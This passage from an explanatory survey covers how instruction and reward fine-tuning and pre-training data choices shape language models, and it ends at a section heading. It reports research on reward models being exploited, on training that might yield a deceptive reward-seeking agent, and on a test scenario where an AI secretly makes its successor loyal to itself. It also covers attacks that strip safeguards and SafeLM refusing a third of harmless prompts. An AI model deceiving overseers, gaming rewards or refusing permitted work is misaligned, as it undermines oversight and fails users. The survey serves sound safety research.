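The damage extended to facts that the model already knew. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions in the category it had known best, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Learning unknown locations could also lead to wrong answers about founders, even though the training set had no questions about founders. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Training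 reinforces this habit because the target is a confident answer whether or not the model has any basis for it.

Training only on the best-known facts gave an accuracy of 40.5%, lower than the 43.6% from training on facts that the model had answered correctly with some prompts but not others. Gekhman and colleagues take the difference as evidence that fine-tuning teaches the model how to use what it knows, as well as how to format an answer. If it taught only the format, the choice between these two sets should matter little.

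Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of the damage. In the half-and-half mixture, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The experiment covers one model and very short answers, and it counts every wrong answer as invented. The result is still a good reason for developers to check their examples against what the base model knows, though this is much harder for long responses with dozens of facts.

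### Errors and gaps in the examples

The next-token loss treats every token of an example response as correct. If 20 of 100 contractors make the same mistake when answering similar questions about food safety, the model with the lowest loss on such questions makes that mistake 20% of the time. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, attributes the same problem in pre-training to the fact that nothing guarantees the text shows desired behaviour, which is also true of example responses.

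Some inherited faults are easy to spot. The developers of an earlier Olmo model noticed that synthetic examples mentioning a cut-off date for the model's knowledge were associated with invented cut-off dates and replies that opened with "As an AI language model...". According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), they removed such examples from the data for two of their models. Developers would find it much harder to notice an error they share with the writers.

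The examples also reflect particular people's judgement. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed about 73% of the time on which response was better. The contractors also followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. The finished model usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm.

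Gaps in the examples are a separate problem, because the model has to generalise from the examples it does have. This can partly work: more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although it often replied in English. It handled false premises less well. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers suspect it did so because few training prompts contained a false premise.

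The most serious safety gap is in tasks that no available writer can do. A contractor who cannot find a subtle flaw in a plan cannot write a response that points it out, and may write a confident approval, which the model is then trained to imitate. More examples from similar writers would not help.

Fine-tuning on responses from a more capable model does not always improve results. The Olmo 3 developers took a 7-billion-parameter model with an average benchmark score of 70.3 and fine-tuned it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, which scored 83.2 on the same tests. The model's average fell to 64.5, and its score dropped on every test. The developers attribute this to the new responses being weaker than those the model had already learned from. When they trained the model to prefer these same responses over much worse ones from a tiny model, its average rose to 72.9.

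## Fine-tuning with a reward, read as a Bayesian update

Instruction fine-tuning needs someone who can write a good response to each training prompt, while reward fine-tuning only needs a way to score the model's own responses. The model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and an optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The cycle repeats with new responses from the updated model. Learning by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning.

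In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The final InstructGPT models were trained with RLHF. For mathematics and coding tasks, a program can assign the reward instead, typically 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

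### Why reward alone collapses the model

The simplest objective is the average reward of the model's output:

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x)

where r(x) is the reward for text x and the sum runs over all texts. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. An adequate one has probability 0.70 and reward 0, a good one has probability 0.25 and reward 1, and a harmful one has probability 0.05 and reward −2. The average reward is 0.15. Moving probability to the good response always raises the average, so the best model under this objective gives the good response every time.

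Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They stress that it would occur even if training explored every possible text and the reward matched human preferences perfectly. A model that always produces the same story, even the best one, is poor at storytelling, and it loses the spread of probabilities that can reveal how uncertain it is. Earlier researchers had seen output become less fluent and more repetitive in tasks from translation to code generation.

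Collapse can also be fast. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find that under idealised learning dynamics, the log odds between two outputs change at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards, so the odds change exponentially. In the example, the odds of the good response against the adequate one start at 1 to 2.8. After enough training to multiply them by 1,000, they are about 357 to 1, and the same amount of training again brings them to about 357,000 to 1.

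### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the distribution it started with, π₀:

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The number β sets the price of moving away. Putting both terms under one sum gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / (π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) )

The product π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives

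π′(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π′)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π = π′. With β = 0.5, the results for the three responses are as follows.

| Response | π₀(x) | r(x) | exp(r(x)/β) | Product | π′(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
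| Adequate | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 27.5% |
| Good | 0.25 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 72.5% |
| Harmful | 0.05 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.0009 | 0.04% |

The original model scores 0.15 on this objective. The collapsed model gets a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.69 for its distance from π₀, so it scores 0.31. The optimum scores 0.47.

The result depends heavily on β. At β = 2, the probability of the good response rises only to 36.5%, and the harmful one still has a probability of 1.6%. At β = 0.1, the good response has a probability of 99.99%, so the distribution has nearly collapsed onto a single response.

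Korbak and colleagues point out that π′ has the form of a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, then rescales. Here the old model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence. This is easier to see after subtracting 1 from all three rewards, which doesn't change the result because the constant cancels in Z. The values of exp(r(x)/β) become 0.135, 1 and 0.0025, which can be read as each response's chance of passing some test. Drawing responses from the old model and keeping only those that pass would give the same 27.5%, 72.5% and 0.04%, and would take about 2.9 draws for each response kept. Reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty therefore targets the same kind of distribution as the graded conditions and rejection sampling described earlier, but builds the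 result into the model's parameters.

The harmful response becomes rare, but it would still appear about 360 times in a million responses. Lowering its reward by a further 1.15 would make it ten times rarer, but no finite reward brings its probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting distribution gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. The remaining probability matters most when someone can choose prompts that make the harmful response more likely.

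### What a reward can impose

Jermyn argues that reward fine-tuning can, in principle, approximate any condition, whether or not it can be written as a prompt. To imitate a prompt, the developer rewards each text for having the prompt's tokens in the right places. Half of the restaurant reviews open with "The soup". If those reviews receive a reward of 5β and all others receive 0, fine-tuning multiplies their probability relative to the rest by 148, and they make up 99.3% of the output. They all receive the same reward, so their probabilities relative to one another do not change, and about 2% of them are still abusive, as when "The soup" is the prompt.

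The same reasoning works for any target distribution q. Setting the reward to β · log(q(x)/π₀(x)) makes the optimum equal to q, as long as every text with nonzero probability under q also has nonzero probability under the original model. To get stories without violence, a developer could give peaceful stories a reward of 0 and violent ones a large negative reward, but this requires a scorer that can tell them apart.

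There are two practical obstacles. Korbak and colleagues note that the optimum may be a distribution that no network of the relevant kind can represent. Jermyn emphasises that training learns only from texts the model samples. In the controlled training runs of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each batch contained eight sampled responses to each of 128 prompts. At that rate, a response that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about once in 977 batches, and the factorisation of a large number would effectively never appear.

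Many training methods compare a model's responses to the same prompt, so a group in which every response fails provides no signal for updating the model. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired responses well.

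### The conditioned-predictor hypothesis

The Bayesian formula describes the output of ideal training, but not the kind of system that produces it. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that training on human feedback only conditions the model's pre-trained distribution, so the model is still a predictor. Alternatively, training may have turned the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. If the hypothesis holds, developers can try to choose a safe condition and a reward that produces it, though many conditions may fit the same rewards. If the model has become an agent, choosing a different condition may not stop it from pursuing its own objective.

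Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model needs some planning mechanism to predict people well, because people plan. Training for helpfulness might begin by selecting a prediction of a very helpful person, then remove everything except the planning mechanism and use it directly to choose the model's output. Second, "what this particular helpful person would write" may take more information to encode than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward. Prompting avoids this second problem because the condition is in the input, whereas fine-tuning has to store it in the parameters. Mixing pre-training data into reward training, or adding a KL penalty, might help by preserving the model's general ability to predict.

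Anthropic's *persona selection model*, described earlier, is similar but allows for some new skills. For example, no character in the pre-training data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the language model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

### Convergence, distance and new goals

The mathematical support for the hypothesis applies at the optimum, which training may not reach. At the optimum, two responses that started out equally likely and earn equal rewards should still be equally likely. In practice, models often settle on one good response and neglect the others, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a systematic departure from the Bayesian result. They attribute this to reward training, which penalises a model for writing things people dislike but hardly at all for leaving out things they would like. Pre-training, by contrast, heavily penalises a model for giving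 low probability to something people write. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that a KL penalty does not prevent the problem, because the model can still collapse onto one of the high-reward answers.

However, a model can lose some variety even when conditioning is exact. Suppose one correct solution has a prior probability of 0.25 and another has 0.0025. If they earn equal rewards, the first remains 100 times as likely as the second, however small β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that with weak penalties and equal rewards, two common settings, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated in this way. A model can therefore lack variety whether or not training reached the optimum.

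The size of the shift is a separate concern because a reward model only approximates people's preferences. Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model trained against one can exploit its mistakes. A large shift favours responses that the original model rarely produced, where the reward model may be least reliable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most 7.4 when β = 0.5, but by as much as e¹⁰⁰ when β = 0.01. Some developers of models for mathematics drop the penalty altogether. Yue and colleagues did so in their training runs, following earlier recipes, to avoid constraining what the model learned.

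Stopping training early also limits the shift. In the idealised dynamics that Sinha and colleagues analyse, stopping at any point gives a distribution of the same form as π′, and β is smaller the longer training runs. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this exact result holds in real training without an explicit penalty. But they cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, at a given distance from the original model, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. They infer that the choice between a penalty and early stopping may matter little in practice.

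The hardest premise to test concerns whether training creates new goals. A predictor of a helpful person and an agent that acts helpful to earn reward could give identical answers to every training prompt. The same paper proposes asking models how they would react to being shut down or whether they want money, and comparing their answers with people's answers. The answers are weak evidence, because a predictor that simulates an ambitious character would give ambitious answers, and a deceptive agent could give modest ones.

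### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

Training on checkable tasks makes it easier to measure whether reward fine-tuning only conditions the base model. If it does, the base model should already be able to produce whatever the trained model produces, given enough attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions were also about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical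 solutions. The researchers conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but made some of those solutions harder to find.

A trained model can outperform its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but do worse when each gets many. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 60% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 30% and the base model's is 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only one problem, while the base model almost certainly solves both.

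Exact conditioning would not have lost any problems, though people often cite these results as evidence that reinforcement learning merely reweights the base model. A model conditioned on being correct would succeed at the first attempt on every problem the base model could ever solve. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% at one attempt, while pass@256 fell. Training had moved the model towards the Bayesian optimum on some problems and away from it on others. With a small KL penalty added, accuracy at one attempt was similar, but pass@128 was much lower.

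Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an informal test of one 14-billion-parameter model, found the same pattern, with the base model ahead at 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They interpret this as sharpening, partly because the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes barely changed. However, the rise at 256 attempts does not fit the claim that training narrows what a model can do.

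Part of the disagreement is about pass@k itself, since a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports gains from training at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of 25 hard school problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, and for the trained model it was 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain the result on those problems, though the sample is small.

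In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared training that rewarded correct answers with training that only made a model's likely outputs likelier (sharpening). Sharpening alone brought limited gains in mathematics, and adding the task reward brought larger and more stable ones. This is evidence that the reward supplies useful information, but it is compatible with viewing fine-tuning as conditioning, because conditioning on correctness also uses information from outside the model.

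The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks in which a model knows the parts but has never seen them combined. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions and withheld the combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill transferred to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that if a model started with the component skills, reinforcement learning gave it a lead that lasted even when the version without it was also allowed many attempts. If earlier fine-tuning had covered the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning caught up within 32 attempts. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains only when earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without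 them, it brought no improvement, although the model had the individual skills.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. Qu taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to change its first digit, then trained them with rewards on sequences of both operations. Before the reward training, all three carried out the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test sequences in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 47.6% at one attempt. Judging by the training logs, Gemma improved because it could already solve six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave the training something to reinforce. After 100 worked examples of combined sequences, the other two models also began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised one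 from 6.4% to 45.2% and the other from 4.6% to 31.1%.

Mathematically, even Gemma's improvement stays within the prior, since the original model gave the correct sequences some tiny probability. This restriction is very weak because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. In practice, it matters more whether anyone could have found the behaviour by sampling the base model, and 9,600 attempts had not been enough for Gemma's test problems.

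Training in stages can reinforce much rarer behaviour. Suppose a task has two steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts, so it completes the whole task once in a million. If the developer first rewards the first step until the model nearly always gets it right, full solutions appear about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to reinforce. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned problems they had never solved before training, once the reward gave finer-grained credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model past its base model's limit, which standard training cannot do effectively because the hardest problems provide no reward.

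Most of this evidence comes from small models, short training runs or artificial tasks. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would surpass its base model. If it does, tests of a base model will be a weaker guide to what the trained version can do. Even testing for the component skills may not be enough. Some of Qu's models had seen the digit-changing operation only inside combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, yet used it correctly in some full solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their success on the combined task from under 1% to between 17% and 40%.

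## Building conditions into pre-training

Prompts and fine-tuning act on a model that has already learned to imitate its whole corpus. Developers can instead change the corpus so that the model learns a condition during pre-training. They can label passages and later ask for text with a particular label, remove passages they don't want the model to learn from, or add passages that show the behaviour they want.

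### Labels in front of the text

An early large example is the model described in *CTRL* (2019). Its developers put a control code, a kind of control token, in front of each training sequence. For a text x with code c, the model learns

π(x | c) = π(x₁ | c) · π(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · π(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

so the code affects even the first token. According to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, and a user could ask for favourable text with the code for reviews followed by a high rating. Each code corresponds to a particular part of the training data. *BOLD* (2021) traces the "Wikipedia" code to the English Wikipedia and the "Opinion" code to a single Reddit forum.

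Castillo and colleagues note that a model given the source of a text as an input does not have to infer the source from the context. Their own model receives its labels through an input separate from the text. The context still matters because it also affects what text comes next from a given source.

Korbak and colleagues used labels to mark quality instead of source. They split documents into segments (sentences or lines of code), scored each segment automatically, and put a "good" token before segments whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good token. They found that labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents.

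In the restaurant example, 900 reviews would get the good label and 100 abusive ones the bad label. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would respond to the good label with the same mixture of neutral and kind reviews that rejection sampling gives, without discarding any attempts. The model would also have learned to write abusive reviews, and would write only those when given the bad label.

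Korbak and colleagues compared this method, which they call conditional training, with standard pre-training and four alternatives:

- Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others to keep the number of training tokens the same.
- Unlikelihood training uses the normal loss on good segments, but lowers the probability of each token in a bad segment.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each segment by exp(r/β), where r is the segment's score.
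- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the score expected at that point.

In the experiments, both regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and significantly weakened the models' general abilities. In theory, reward-weighted regression should work well. Its loss is lowest for a model that multiplies each segment's probability in the corpus by exp(r/β) and rescales, which is the same form as the optimum of reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

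The experiments covered toxic language, leaked personal information and badly formatted Python code. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard pre-training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. Korbak and colleagues also used closeness to GPT-3's distribution as a rough measure of general ability. No other method beat conditional training on both unwanted text and general ability in any of the three tasks. Filtering also reduced unwanted text a great deal, but on two tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

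The toxicity scores came from Detoxify, the classifier that had also labelled the training data, so they show that the model learned to avoid what Detoxify counts as toxic. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of insult, those insults get the good label in training and a low toxicity score in the test.

After ten rounds of automated search for adversarial prompts, conditional training still did up to ten times better than standard pre-training on toxicity and personal information. But every method's average score kept getting worse from round to round, with no clear sign of levelling off.

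### Labelling from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels could be introduced later in training. They took models that had completed half or nine-tenths of standard pre-training and applied the feedback methods only to the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 330 million tokens. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labelling throughout, 0.0018 with the longer fine-tuning run and 0.0023 with the shorter one. After ten rounds of attack, the model trained with labels throughout scored only as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one round.

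Even the shorter of these fine-tuning runs used 10% of the training tokens, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% in the earlier work that Korbak and colleagues cite. However, the model trained on labelled data throughout still saw two to ten times as many labelled tokens as the fine-tuned ones, so the experiment does not show whether labelling early matters more than labelling a lot. Korbak and colleagues also tried reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because it did not perform competitively with supervised fine-tuning.

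### Labels that come with the data

Web pages already have addresses, so a model can be conditioned on them without the classifier and computing power needed to score a corpus. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method called MeCo, which puts each document's address before its text and omits the addresses at the end of training so that the model also works without them. MeCo made pre-training up to 33% faster. Putting a suitable address in the prompt also improved the model's performance and reduced harmful output. The researchers did not study how the method interacts with later fine-tuning.

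Training with metadata does not always help. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with a controlled hidden structure. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring this structure from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. This is probably because a model that is told the source of every document gets less practice at inferring it. The weakness could matter in practice, because people often write short prompts and rarely include a web address.

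### Removing text

If a developer removes every abusive review before training, the model should write the same mixture of reviews as a labelled model does after the good label. But the labelled model has also learned what abuse looks like, because its training data included some. Filtering may therefore be better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something, but worse when the model has to respond to an abusive user. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn to continue such text safely.

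The best evidence for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents, and more than 90% of the corpus passed without being flagged. In the full version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and removed those it judged to be related to biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

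To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, the researchers removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

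Filtering was most useful for models with public weights, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

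This resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than extra training steps, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested, alone or in combination, resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The researchers suggest that the weakness to supplied passages could be useful if a model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive facts.

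Filtering seems to affect a model's behaviour less than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models and found that those trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A prompt full of examples could also make the filtered models misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn the tendency from many other sources. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

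### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also add text to the pre-training data instead of labelling or removing it. A base model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" predicts what an AI assistant would do, partly from the text about AI systems in its training data. If most of that text describes machines that deceive their makers, the model may predict deception. New documents can change this prediction even if the existing ones stay in the data.

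Tice and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the first AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and about 2,800 in which it makes the bad one. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

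One model trained on ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed documents that a word list flagged as being about AI, about 9% of the corpus. Two more models trained on ordinary data plus either the good or the bad examples, which made up about 1% of the total. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pre-training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
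|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary data shows no strong leaning either way. The fall to 9% is much more informative. The similar fall on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the specific situations in the documents, although a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

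Good examples lowered the rate from 45% to 9%, but bad examples raised it only to 51%, and did not raise it at all on the textbook questions. These results do not fit the idea that a model behaves like the average AI in its corpus. If the model averaged the new examples with everything else about AI in its corpus, the good examples would need 80% of the weight to lower the rate to 9%. Bad examples with the same weight should then raise it to 89%.

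Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same instruction data, the Dolci-Instruct mixture, and trained them on pairs of better and worse responses. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pre-training data included good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the model pre-trained on ordinary data. The model whose data included bad examples also did better than the ordinary-data model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, filtering out every account of misbehaving AI could be counterproductive.

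Some results were unfavorable. Post-training slightly raised the misalignment rate of the model trained on good examples, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the focus on misuse in the post-training safety data. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. After post-training, models with added good examples scored an average of two to four percentage points lower on seven tests of general ability. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the examples were present throughout. The researchers could afford only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

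The questions test little of the behaviour that matters most. Each lasts a single turn and spells out both options, so the model doesn't have to notice a harmful shortcut, take it or conceal it. Tice and colleagues say that models of this size can't handle the long tasks with tools that a more realistic test would need.

### Rewritten documents and a synthetic persona

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined all three approaches in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages with an explanation of the context or the risks. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The rewritten corpus came to about 100 billion tokens. They also turned the most harmful passages into dialogues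 in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles.

SafeLM also has a label for harmful content, but uses it differently from how Korbak and colleagues use their good token. The model learns when the label is likely to appear. During generation, a search procedure compares possible continuations and favours those after which the label is least likely. Because the model itself detects harmful content, detection can only be as good as what it learned from the labelled data.

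Maini and colleagues report that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard tests of ability. They acknowledge that the model also refuses harmless requests somewhat more often. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models of the same size. When they applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attack may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

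Minder and colleagues wanted to expose the model to the character of its future assistant during pre-training. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had a language model write short first-person comments on existing documents from the point of view of someone who holds those values. They inserted comments into about 10% of the documents, including all those classified as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. Each comment responds only to the text before it and follows a marker that also introduces the assistant's replies in later fine-tuning. The comments average 53 tokens and made the corpus only about 0.55% larger.

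The larger models in the study had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues tested them on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. Models trained with the comments throughout pre-training made the risky choice about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. This gain appeared only if later fine-tuning used responses written in the same character. A model fine-tuned on ordinary responses to the same prompts had still learned the character but didn't adopt it as the assistant's.

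Other evidence also suggests that the comments had a lasting effect. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checked whether the finished model still cited it. The model trained on the comments cited the article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model trained without them never cited it.

The protection against attacks was easier to remove. Changing the marker before the assistant's turn, or blocking the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, made all the models vulnerable. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples did too, raising the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. Through all these changes, the models that saw the comments from the start kept their lead on the dilemmas, though their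 scores got worse. The dilemmas were also two-option questions, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the options because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely.

### Early or late in pre-training

The studies had different results on when the added text should appear. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout, and they used about a tenth as much synthetic text. In Minder and colleagues' larger models, comments added only at the end of pre-training did not improve results on the dilemmas, but they protected against attacks at least as well as comments added throughout.

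One possible explanation is that the two studies required different amounts of generalisation. Tice and colleagues' documents show AI systems making the kind of choice the model is tested on. Minder and colleagues' comments discuss ordinary web pages, so the model has to apply the same values to an unfamiliar dilemma. Late training may be enough for the first task but not for the second. Neither study compared the two kinds of text directly, so this is only a guess.

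Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that the last data a model sees in pre-training can affect how well it keeps refusing harmful requests after further training, even when earlier tests show almost no difference. They made six versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. After identical instruction fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. They then trained all six on general preference data. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the version that had ended pre-training on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the version that had ended on safety text.

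The safety text had to come last, because it did not give the same protection when the researchers put more web text after it. The effect also almost disappeared when the final stage was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the training before it. A final stage equal to 1% of the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4 would need 330 billion tokens, but Lu and colleagues' safety corpus had only 219 million distinct ones.

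### Transferring safety between models

Most developers cannot repeat pre-training for every model they want to make safe. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to models with ordinary pre-training. The model being trained, called the student, writes responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each token, SafeLM computes its own next-token probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to them. Because the student writes the responses, training corrects it in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

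The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured how much more often attacks succeeded. The success rate rose by 5.00 percentage points for a student of SafeLM's size, compared with 11.58 for a similar model that had only ordinary safety training. The student averaged 48.20% on tests of general ability, compared with 27.42% for SafeLM after the same safety training. The method also worked on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

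The students acquired some of SafeLM's durability through fine-tuning, so a model can benefit from safety pre-training without going through it. This complicates the case for acting during pre-training. But the teacher still needs safety pre-training, and a student can also learn the teacher's mistakes about what is harmful.

### Labellers, fixed choices and small models

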